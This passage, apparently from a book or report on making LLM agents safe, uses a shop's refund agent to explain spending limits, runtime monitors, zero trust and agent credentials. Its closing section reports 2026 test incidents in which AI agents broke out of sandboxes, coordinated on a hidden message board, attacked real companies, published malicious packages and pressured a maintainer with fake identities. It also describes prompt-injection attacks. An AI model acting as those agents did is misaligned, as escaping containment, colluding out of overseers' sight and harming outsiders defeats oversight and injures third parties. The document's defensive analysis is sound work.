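*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a "cumulative sum violation". In its example, a company's purchasing agent makes three purchases of $90, each under a $100 limit, that together break a daily limit of $250. A check like ScopeGate, which looks at each call separately, can't detect the violation. Sha describes a similar danger with a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does with the button.

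The shop therefore needs a running total. Suppose its managers decide that the agent must never refund more than £2,000 in an hour. They set up a monitor that reads the payment processor's reports and can switch off the refund tool, but this takes two minutes. If the tool allows at most ten refunds in any two minutes, it could pay out another £1,000 before it stops. The agent can therefore keep issuing refunds only while

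refunds in the past hour + £1,000 ≤ £2,000

The monitor has to switch off the tool as soon as the total passes £1,000. If the forum's claims arrive 18 seconds apart, the twelfth refund brings the total to £1,080. Six more go out before the tool stops, and the shop loses £1,620 instead of £18,000.

Unlike a car, a refund can wait, so the shop doesn't need a safety margin. The refund tool can hold each payment, add it to the hourly total, and refuse it if the new total is over £2,000. It would pay 22 refunds and refuse the 23rd. *APEX* (2026), a system for payments by agents, checks each payment against a daily budget in the same way before settling it.

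If 50 claims arrive together and the tool checks them all before recording any, each check uses a total of £0 and the shop pays £4,500. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) avoids this by reserving the amount in the same indivisible step that approves it. Recording costs only after the money is spent causes a smaller error. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested LiteLLM, a gateway that limits what agents spend on model calls. LiteLLM recorded the cost of each call only after the call had finished, so spending exceeded the budget, on average, by the cost of the call that crossed the limit.

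The managers also have to decide when the agent may start again. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor "latched" if the fallback stays in control until a release condition is met. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the system is back in a safe state, which in the shop would mean paying the forum's remaining claims at £1,980 an hour. A latched monitor that sends all refunds to staff until someone has read a few of the emails would be better. Even then, claims that arrive at 20 an hour cost £1,800 an hour and may never reach the limit. The shop would lose the full £18,000 in ten hours, so it also needs a limit on the daily total.

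### Preventing a refund and making one happen

Security engineers often build a reference monitor as a small component called a security kernel. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could also guarantee safety, and concluded that it could rigorously rule out certain "faults of commission". These are harmful actions, such as paying £900 for a phone case, as distinct from faults of omission, which are failures to do something necessary, such as refunding a customer who is owed £35.

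Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, designed a kernel to run alongside software that is unreliable or of unknown quality, drawing on their work on an experimental device for brain surgery. The shop is in much the same position with its rented model. It could state its own guarantee like this:

for every sequence of calls the agent might make, refunds in any hour ≤ £2,000

An agent that makes no calls also satisfies this condition. The kernel can refuse a call, but it cannot detect that a call should have arrived and didn't.

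A limit can even cause omissions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a "budget race", in which a malicious call uses up an allowance and the monitor then blocks the agent's legitimate call. A budget restricts how many calls go through, not which ones. Once the forum has used up the shop's £2,000, the woman with the cracked kettle gets nothing from the agent that hour.

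An experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) produced both kinds of fault. Someone asked a support agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, but the agent's role allowed at most $500 per call. The right response was to pay nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority. When the agent could call the refund tool directly and the platform enforced no limit, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund over $500 went out. But in nine of 60 trials the agent paid a smaller refund that nobody had approved, and in three others it didn't finish passing the request on. Preventing the smaller refunds would take another rule, such as requiring a manager's recorded approval.

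### When the agent has the facts wrong

A limit contains the damage from a bad request without explaining it. STPA looks for the explanation in the controller's process model, its beliefs about what it controls. The agent's is hard to pin down, because it is whatever the model's output treats as true about the order, and that comes from the prompt and from training. An engineer can't open the model and correct the entry for "refund limit". She can change what feedback reaches the prompt:

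| Unsafe behavior | What the agent has wrong | Possible cause | Better feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests £900 for a phone case | The refund limit | The customer's email stated a new one | The refund tool reports the real limit when it refuses |
| Refunds order 4417 instead of 4471 | Which kettle cracked | The numbers look alike | The runtime asks the customer to confirm the item and delivery address |
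| Requests a second £35 for one kettle | Whether the shop has already paid | The result of the first refund never arrived | The order record shows refunds that are still in progress |
| Doesn't refund a customer who is owed £35 | Whether she sent a photo | The runtime dropped the attachment | The runtime reports that an attachment is missing |

Better feedback is the only one of these remedies that helps with the last row, since no limit on refunds will produce one.

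The monitor also has a process model, which can be wrong. If a refund never reaches the log, the hourly total is too low. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found a similar hazard in a safety-analysis tool, an unlogged call to the model. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation system could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't intervene when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. The shop, by contrast, should stop all refunds if it can't read the total, because a delayed refund does little harm.

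People higher up the control structure can also be wrong about the agent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to the data scientists who modify a system's language models. It checks each change against STPA's list of ways a command can be unsafe, and reports that language models were useful for working through the list. Carlucci and colleagues propose a constraint for when an AI company's model becomes more capable than its safeguards allow for. The company must detect the mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. The shop would have a similar mismatch on a smaller scale if it changed its refund tool to allow 50 refunds in two minutes but left its slow monitor set for ten.

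Doshi and colleagues turn the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce. For their calendar agent, a "blocklist" rule keeps private details out of emails, and a "mustlist" rule addresses omissions by requiring an email to every attendee after each change to a meeting. They described the agent and its rules in Alloy, a language whose analyzer checks every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. The analyzer quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent. It found no leak once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell everyone. They tested only a simplified description of an agent and left enforcing the rules on a real one to future work.

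A mustlist works when code can detect that the required action is due. The shop's runtime could make sure a confirmation email follows every refund, since refunds are in its records. It can't require a refund for every genuine complaint, because the model classifies complaints as genuine or not.

### Runtime assurance for agents

Several 2026 systems add monitors or fallbacks to agents. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to learned agents in mission-critical engineering. When a rules engine rejects an agent's output, a validated program takes over, such as a solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm. This works because engineers already have validated programs for those jobs, but the shop has none for reading complaints.

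*Soteria* (2026) objects that existing monitors block a call without offering a verified way to continue. Its planner builds a plan for the whole task from parts verified in advance, then checks the plan against rules that a language model helped to write and people reviewed. If a check fails, the planner gets a specific explanation and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. In tests, Soteria's task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. However, when Soteria can't fully verify a plan, it continues with the strongest partly verified one, whereas the fallback in Simplex is the part that engineers trust most.

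*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines recorded messages and tool calls from agents, and sorts policies by what a monitor has to know to enforce them:

| Policy depends on | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| The current call | The refund is at most £100 |
| Earlier events | The card came from a lookup of this order |
| Earlier events and their timing | That lookup happened in the past ten minutes |
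| The meaning of text | The reply doesn't tell a customer to use a cracked kettle |

The monitors in the study can't enforce the last kind, because they check the structure of the record and not what the words mean.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Auto GCAS uses measurable quantities, such as height and speed, and engineers have equations for how an aircraft moves. The money leaving the shop is also easy to measure, but the danger in a sentence about a kettle is not. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the idea of a safety monitor to changes that agents propose to cloud computing systems. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgment about whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

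The F-16 also has a known fallback. Auto GCAS always performs the same maneuver, a roll to level wings and a hard pull upward, which engineers could verify in advance. A reasonable equivalent for the shop's refunds is to hold the payment and call a member of staff. For the kettle, it is a fixed reply asking the customer not to use it until someone has answered. But stopping isn't always safe. If Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent stops after moving a meeting and before telling anyone, people turn up at the wrong time. When an agent could be doing almost anything, no single fallback would always leave its work in a safe state.

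*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting these methods to language-driven controllers as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test in which a language model proposes industrial actions and a separate program judges them, takes its design from runtime assurance but doesn't claim the same formal guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using runtime assurance where a simple controller would do. Likewise, if most of the shop's customers have one of four complaints, an ordinary web form might handle those complaints without a model.

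Estimates of random failure don't apply to attacks either. In civil aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours. The shop can't calculate a comparable figure for attacks, because its record of honest mistakes is a poor guide to them. The forum's members all use wording that somebody has already found to work. The reliability formula in Foo's slides includes the developers' effort but not an attacker's.

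The £2,000 limit doesn't depend on any such estimate. It holds whether bad requests arise by chance or because someone searched for them, provided that nobody can tamper with the total. But an attacker can still use the limit against the shop. If a few people make enough false claims each morning to trigger it, honest customers will wait all day for staff, and the managers may raise the limit to £20,000 to stop the complaints. One F-16 pilot predicted a similar reaction to Auto GCAS, saying that pilots would turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

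## What does zero trust change when AI agents work across networks?

The refund tool's limits apply to every call, but the tool cannot yet identify the caller. A small shop might decide which calls to accept by location, allowing those from any computer on its own network and rejecting all others. A thief who got into one of those computers, perhaps the old one that prints delivery labels, could then refund his friends' orders at up to £2,000 an hour.

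Zero trust is a security architecture in which each request is evaluated separately and network location alone never earns access, so a refund call from the label computer would go through the same checks as a call from a stranger's laptop. Companies developed the idea for people and their devices, and governments now recommend it for AI agents too.

### The perimeter and its failure

Perimeter security protects a company's network at its boundary. Firewalls filter the traffic that crosses the boundary, and people prove who they are when they enter. Once inside, they can reach many files and programs. This suited a company whose staff and computers were all in one building.

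*Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), describes two ways perimeter security broke down. An attacker who got past the perimeter could move freely between internal systems, which security engineers call lateral movement. Companies also began to use remote staff, personal phones and rented cloud services, so they no longer had a single perimeter. Even the shop lacks one. Its model may run on the AI company's servers and its mailbox on another company's, and the staff member who handles difficult cases may work from home.

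In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security managers, publicized the idea of "de-perimeterization", or relying less on network location. The US Department of Defense had a similar plan called "black core", which focused on securing individual transactions. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust". Google put the idea into practice in its BeyondCorp program, which gave employees access according to who they were and which device they used, whether they were in the office or a café.

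The US government's Trusted Internet Connections program also moved away from relying only on the network perimeter. Its first two versions required federal agencies to route their outside connections through monitored points, and treated everything behind those points as trusted. The third version lets agencies enforce security at other points along a data flow.

### Seven tenets

Despite the name, a company that adopts zero trust still relies on many parts of its system. It just stops treating location or ownership as a reason to rely on them. Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they call an ideal that a given organization may not fully reach:

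| Tenet | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | The order database, mailbox and refund tool each have their own access rules |
| Secure all communication, whatever network it uses | The runtime encrypts its refund calls even when the tool is in the same room |
| Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege needed | Permission to look up an order doesn't open the refund tool |
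| Decide by a policy that considers the requester, the device and the circumstances | A call that passes at noon might need a second check at 3 a.m. |
| Monitor the condition of every device and program | A server with missing security updates loses access to the refund tool |
| Authenticate and authorize before access, and keep doing so | A case that stays open all week doesn't keep Monday's permission |
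| Collect information and use it to improve security | The shop changes its rules after reading a month of refused calls |

Some trust always remains beyond the last check. Rose and colleagues call this area an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then treated as equally safe. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting, as if every aircraft had guards at its door. This shrinks the zone but doesn't remove it. In the shop, the zone would contain the refund tool's code and the password it uses with the payment processor, so a bug in that code could still pay the wrong amount.

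The tenets cover the shop's staff, computers and partners, but not the general public. The shop can't require customers to install security updates before they send a complaint. It can require registered customers to log in, and it can watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in requests from unknown kinds of web browser. But anyone can still send it an email, so zero trust has to mainly control what the agent can do after the email arrives.

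### Making the decision

Zero trust divides access control among three components. The policy engine decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access. The policy administrator carries out that decision and issues any credential the session needs. The enforcement point sits in front of the resource and opens or closes the connection as the administrator directs.

These components exchange messages on a control plane, which is separate from the data plane that carries ordinary work. The runtime sends its refund calls on the data plane, so a customer's email can't reach the policy engine as a command. A prompt, however, carries instructions and data together in one channel.

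The policy engine uses five kinds of information: the request itself, records about the requester, records about the device, the resource's own requirements, and reports of current threats. It can treat these as criteria that a request must meet in full, or combine them into a score. With a score, a request can pass despite failing an essential check. Suppose the shop gives 40 points for the agent's identity, 30 for an up-to-date server, 20 for normal business hours and 10 for the right card, and requires 85. A refund to a stranger's card would score 90 and go through, so the shop should make the right card a criterion instead.

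Rose and colleagues recommend that the engine ideally also consider the requester's recent history. In their example, someone in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the engine sends an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. An engine that evaluated each request separately could miss this, because the account has permission to open each of those records.

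### One refund, step by step

The £35 refund for the cracked kettle, order 4471, might go like this in a shop where a staff member approves each refund:

1. The runtime proves that it is the support agent. The shop has given the agent an identity of its own, with a private key, which is a secret number that the runtime uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature without knowing the number.
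2. A staff member logs in, reads the complaint and delegates one power to the agent, to refund up to £35 on order 4471 to the card on the order. She doesn't give the agent her password.
3. The policy engine checks that she may delegate this and that the agent may receive it. The policy administrator then issues a token, a signed piece of data that works for ten minutes. It names the agent, the staff member, the order, the amount and the card, along with the only services that should accept it.
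4. The model outputs the refund call, and the runtime attaches the token. The token never goes into the prompt, so no email can get the model to copy it into a reply.
5. The enforcement point in front of the refund tool checks the token and the runtime's signature. The policy engine checks that nothing important has changed, for instance that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.
6. The payment service makes its own decision. It gives no credit to the request for coming from the shop's network. It checks the token again, confirms that it hasn't already paid out on it, and sends £35 to the card. Its log shows that the agent acted for this staff member.

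Engineers can build much of this from existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center, lists several that the center might use. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing identities to programs, and OAuth lets a program act with some of a person's authority. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, adds two OAuth extensions. Rich Authorization Requests would let the token specify a £35 refund on one order instead of refunds in general. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

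Many people give the agent their own passwords as a shortcut. Others give it an API key, a code that often stays valid for months and works for anyone who has it. Fisher and Galluzzo report that people often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If the support agent used the staff member's password, the payment service's log would show that she issued the refund, and she would have a hard time proving that the agent did it.

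The six steps require the staff member to read every complaint, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. A manager could instead delegate refunds of up to £100 on any recent order until six o'clock. The phone-case customer's request for £900 would still fail, but a request for £12 for a phone case with nothing wrong with it would pass every check.

### How agents weaken a perimeter

A firewall blocks unwanted connections, but the shop wants its customers' email. The agent puts the text of each email in its prompt, next to the shop's instructions. The prompt is a little like the airport's departure area, where everything mixes freely after one check at most. The stranger who wrote the phone-case email doesn't need to connect to the refund tool, because the agent can do that for him from inside the network.

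Agents also join services that used to be separate. An employee's credential for the order database lets her read orders, and her credential for the mailbox lets her send email. An agent that holds both can copy an order into an email in a second, and if it can read from and write to n services, it creates up to

n(n − 1)

one-way paths between them. With five services that makes 20 paths. The shop may have approved all five credentials without anyone considering the 20 paths. Booth and colleagues raise part of this problem when they ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user with access to the separate pieces should receive the result.

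The support agent might also pass work to other agents. Suppose it asks a returns agent to arrange for a courier to collect the kettle. The returns agent needs the customer's address but has no reason to issue refunds. If Aᵢ is the set of actions that the i-th person or agent in the chain may delegate, the last agent should have at most

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

and its permission should end when the earliest permission in the chain ends. If the support agent simply hands over its own credentials, the returns agent can issue refunds as well, and so can anyone who takes control of it. NIST points to a developing specification called Transaction Tokens that would carry the details of a delegation down such a chain and help narrow it at each step.

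Agents can also inherit trust that nobody meant to give them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only once, when it installs the agent, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and can use the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

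In another, more everyday scenario, an agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. Its owner connects it to another company's scheduling program without properly reviewing that program's privileges, and an attacker takes over the program. Because the agent keeps relying on permissions it stored at startup, the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and then reach the neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. Both scenarios are invented, so they show how such an attack could work but not how often one happens.

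### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and published it on May 1, 2026. Their broadest advice is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and consider whether a simpler process would work or whether the task is needed at all.

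Much of the detailed advice applies zero trust to agents. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and agents should authenticate every call to each other and to other services. The company should keep a register of its agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. Central policy decision points should approve or deny each action. An agent shouldn't change its own privileges, and it should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. When the situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and pass the case to a person.

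The shop could easily follow most of this, but it is less clear whether it should use an agent for refunds at all. A £35 refund is low-risk by most standards, but an order database full of names and addresses is sensitive. The guidance warns against letting an agent approved for low-risk tasks move on to riskier ones by itself. On a strict reading, the agent could draft refunds from a few order details, and staff would still issue them.

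Some of the advice depends on the models it is meant to restrain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy, and that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. If the shop runs the same model in all of them, an email that misleads one may well mislead the rest. But the guidance also recommends overlapping layers of protection and, for high-stakes actions, a person's approval as well as the agents'.

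NIST's work is at an earlier stage. The concept paper it published in February consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how zero trust applies to agents, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to log what it did and on whose behalf. They ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions it will have to take. They also ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage if it succeeds.

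The planned project covers agents inside a company, where the company can observe and control them. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. For example, a customer's own AI agent might soon write to the shop about her kettle, and this project wouldn't help the shop decide how much authority to give that agent.

Public comments on the paper closed on April 2. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a listing for a conference talk in November. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the cybersecurity center's page for the project, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The center has released a summary of the comments and opened an online hub, but it still lists the project as soliciting comments and hasn't yet drafted a project description, so the shop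 will have to make its own choices for now.

NIST also proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025, which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of systems. The proposal included one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

### Valid credentials, wrong purpose

A hijacked agent still has valid credentials. If the phone-case email misleads the model, the runtime still signs the call with the right key, from the right server, during business hours. Verifying the agent's identity shows which agent sent the request, but not whether the request serves the shop's purpose or the customer's.

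Rose and colleagues acknowledged a version of this in 2020. They wrote that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, and that zero trust mainly keeps the attacker from going further. They also warned that an attacker could trick a software agent into doing a task the attacker lacks the privilege to do.

A misled agent is harder to detect than a stolen key, however. The five kinds of information available to the policy engine show why:

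| Information | A thief uses the agent's stolen key from his own computer | An email misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The request | It may come from unfamiliar software | It comes from the shop's usual runtime |
| The requester | The name is right, but the place or hour may be wrong | The name, place and hour are all normal |
| The device | The shop has no record of it | It is the shop's own server, fully updated |
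| The resource's requirements | The call fails if the shop ties the key to one machine | The call passes if the refund is within the limits |
| Current threats | The thief's network address may be on a list of known attackers | The email came from an ordinary customer's account |

Each row is a chance for the policy engine to catch the thief. In the last column, only the limits could stop the refund, and they can't stop a false claim for £12.

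Several readers made the same objection in comments under Fisher and Galluzzo's post. One wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another pointed out that after an agent receives permission, it can change tools, delegate to another agent or find a different path to its goal. Each identity and permission can then be valid even though the sequence as a whole has departed from what the person originally authorized.

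Agents can also act outside their purpose without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. Checking the assistant's identity would not have revealed a problem with either action.

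### Do narrower credentials help?

The usual response is to narrow what each credential covers. If 3,000 of the shop's orders are recent enough for a refund, the manager's all-day delegation lets a misled agent refund any of them until it reaches the hourly limit. The staff member's delegation covers only order 4471, so an agent using it can't refund any other order, however badly it is misled.

How much this helps depends on who chooses the order number. Suppose the model reads an email, names order 4417 by mistake, and the runtime automatically requests a token for that order. The policy administrator then issues a valid token for the wrong sister's kettle order. In this setup, narrow tokens would limit the damage from a stolen token but do little about a misled or mistaken model. To prevent this, the number has to come from somewhere the model can't affect, such as a page on the shop's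 website where the customer logs in and selects the order herself.

The refund experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* had a similar result. The limit on the agent's role reduced the loss, but the agent still paid some smaller refunds that nobody had approved.

Short-lived credentials mostly address theft. If a thief copies a token at a random point in its life, he can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and five minutes for a ten-minute one. A short lifetime doesn't limit a hijacked agent, because the runtime will request a new token as soon as the old one expires. It does help the shop's managers stop an agent. Once they tell the policy administrator to stop issuing tokens, even a service that never checks back with the policy engine will refuse the agent within ten minutes.

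The shop could also watch for unusual behavior. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorized behavior and a way to halt an agent. Monitoring might catch the discount forum's 200 claims for £90, since the agent doesn't normally refund so many orders in an hour. It would probably miss a single false claim that looked like every other complaint.

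Normal behavior is also harder to define for an agent than for a person in a personnel department. The Five Eyes guidance notes that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical. If the shop switches to a new model, the pattern of refunds may change overnight without any malicious cause.

False alarms would be a problem too. Gao and colleagues' detector gives a rough idea of how many to expect, although it doesn't look for unusual patterns over time. If five of the shop's next 1,000 refund calls were unauthorized, a monitor with that detector's error rates would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about 67 legitimate ones. A person with no other duties could review 70 refunds a week.

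An agent that asks a person to approve every action trains them to click "allow" just to stop the requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password sends login requests to her phone until she approves one. Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce requests. The staff member might approve a plan to look up order 4471, refund £35 and write to the customer, then hear from the agent again only if it needed to do something else.

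None of these replies fully answers the objection. A credential can specify an order, an amount, a card and a time, but it can't show whether the kettle was really cracked. Narrow delegation comes closest, because it turns as much of the purpose as possible into conditions that code can check. The shop depends on the model's judgment or a person's for the rest.

Zero trust still helps the shop because it protects the checks that do work. An enforcement point at the payment service would refuse any request without the right token, wherever it came from, so neither the agent nor the thief at the label computer could bypass the £100 limit by going straight to the payment processor. This helps the shop meet Anderson's requirement that a check cover every access.

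### More trust boundaries

A network with a perimeter has one main trust boundary, and zero trust adds one in front of every resource. If the runtime and the refund tool shared access rights, an engineer could leave out the trust boundary between them on the shop's data-flow diagram. Under zero trust, she would give them separate rights and draw the boundary. She also has to add the policy engine, the policy administrator and the service that issues identities to the diagram, along with the data flows between them.

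These additions become part of the trusted computing base. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can change the policy engine's rules could disrupt the whole organization by mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could grant access to an attacker. Instead of relying on everything inside its network, the shop now depends much more heavily on the few programs that decide who gets in.

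The safety analyst drew the system boundary around the parts that the shop's designers control. Under zero trust, owning a network gives the shop no reason to trust the parts that run on it, so the same rules apply whether the refund tool runs in the shop's back office or on a server rented from a cloud company. Ownership still matters to the analyst because it helps determine who can fix a part when it causes a hazard.

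The shop will probably rent some of the new parts. If a cloud company runs the policy engine and accidentally takes it offline, the refund tool may refuse every call, and customers owed money will have to wait. The payment service also applies its own policy, which the shop can negotiate but can't write. The analyst can keep his boundary around the model, runtime, tools and staff, but several decisions that keep a refund safe would then be made outside it, by software the shop's designers don't control.

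## What did the 2026 test incidents show about assumed boundaries?

Before the shop lets its agent refund real customers, its developers will probably test the agent on invented complaints. They might connect it to a copy of the refund tool that they believe can't reach the payment processor. If the copy still contains the real password for the processor, each test refund will send real money, and the developers may not find out until they read the shop's bank statement.

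Organizations that test AI models relied on similar beliefs in 2026, with more serious results. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had targeted people or companies that had no part in the test. All three were measuring how well models could attack computer systems, so they had removed some of the safeguards that the models have in public use. OpenAI and Anthropic believed their agents couldn't reach the internet, while AISI had deliberately given its agents access.

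### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so an internal service supplied them with copies of public software packages. OpenAI believed the boundary was around the sandboxes and the package service was a controlled opening in it. The rest of OpenAI's research network and the internet were outside the boundary.

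The assumption that failed was that an agent with no direct route to the internet had no route at all. The package service could contact outside computers itself:

agent → package service → internet

OpenAI calls such routes "transitive paths" in its technical report on the incident. On July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service and reached the internet. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed publicly. Between July 11 and 13, the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to break into parts of its production systems and copy private data and code.

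Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents also stored material in a user's account at a second company and broke into an application that someone was running on a third company's servers. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The sandboxes didn't keep the agents apart either. OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for the package service, and in May some began using it to leave notes for one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organizations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a shared, unsanctioned "message board" on which the agents coordinated the break-in. In a summary, Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used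 it between July 7 and 13.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first reached the internet through the package service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity made the package service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it and stopped giving new work the shared credentials. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

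Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

### Anthropic's false statement

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. The models' task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic believed the environment was sealed and told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access.

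In fact the open internet lay beyond the fictional network, and the models could reach it without exploiting any flaw. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, so nobody had closed the connection. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed:

| Model | What it attacked | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | That company, whose user data the model downloaded and some of whose records it deleted |
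| Claude Mythos 5 | Any computer that installed a malicious package it had published in a public software registry | The owners of 15 systems, including a security company whose database the model then entered |
| An internal research model | Real systems it found by scanning about 9,000 targets | A company whose application it broke into |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems, after it was unable to abort its task | The owners of those systems |

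The two organizations Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic admits in its August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about what the model can reach.

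If the shop's developers write in the test prompt that the refund tool can't pay real money, and they are wrong, nothing in the prompt forbids a real payment. An instruction not to pay real money would still apply, but the model might not follow it, so the developers should also remove the password.

### AISI's open network

AISI also ran its agents in sandboxes, and no agent broke out or attacked AISI's other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools for a hacking exercise on a simulated network.

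AISI relied on the scope of the task as the boundary between the agents and real people and their software projects. It assumed that the agents would use the internet for the exercise and leave everyone else alone, but it hadn't told them to. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary before with models trained to behave well.

Between July 25 and 28, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of its tests, though some of the agents' actions had a limited effect outside the tests.

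In all, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The developers' filters against hacking were off, and some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within its scope. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

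OpenAI and Anthropic had isolation failures, in which agents reached systems that should have been out of reach. AISI had a failure of authorization scope. Its agents reached only the public internet, as the testers had intended, but took unauthorized actions there that a stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented.

The shop's support agent is more like AISI's agents than OpenAI's because it can't do its job without customers' email and the refund tool. The shop therefore can't cut off the agent's access to either and has to limit what the agent does with them. AISI says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries," and it plans to limit its agents in much the same way, with finer controls on which parts of the internet they can reach and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

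### The incidents in a threat model

The shop's security engineer traced attacks inward, from a customer's email to the refund tool, but in these tests the attacks started at the agents, inside the system, and went outward. No malicious email had misled the agents, although OpenAI found that messages from other agents had drawn some of them away from their tasks. An engineer who treated the agents as honest deputies would have had little reason to expect these attacks. To anticipate them, she would have needed to assume that a model might produce any behavior.

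She would also have needed to draw more than the intended data flows. A diagram of OpenAI's hacking test as the company meant it to work probably wouldn't include Hugging Face, since the agents weren't supposed to contact it. The diagram would include the package service, though. Applying Hernan and colleagues' rule that something must write to every data store, she would ask where the packages came from. The service had to send requests to the internet to fetch them, so she could then ask whether an agent could influence those requests.

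A second missing flow ran from one agent to another. A diagram with a single circle for "the agent" would omit it, because that circle would stand for many copies that could all leave messages in the same package service. The shop would have this problem if it ran a separate copy of its agent for each customer and let every copy write to a shared folder. One customer's instructions could then reach the copy handling another customer's refund.

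### The incidents in a hazard analysis

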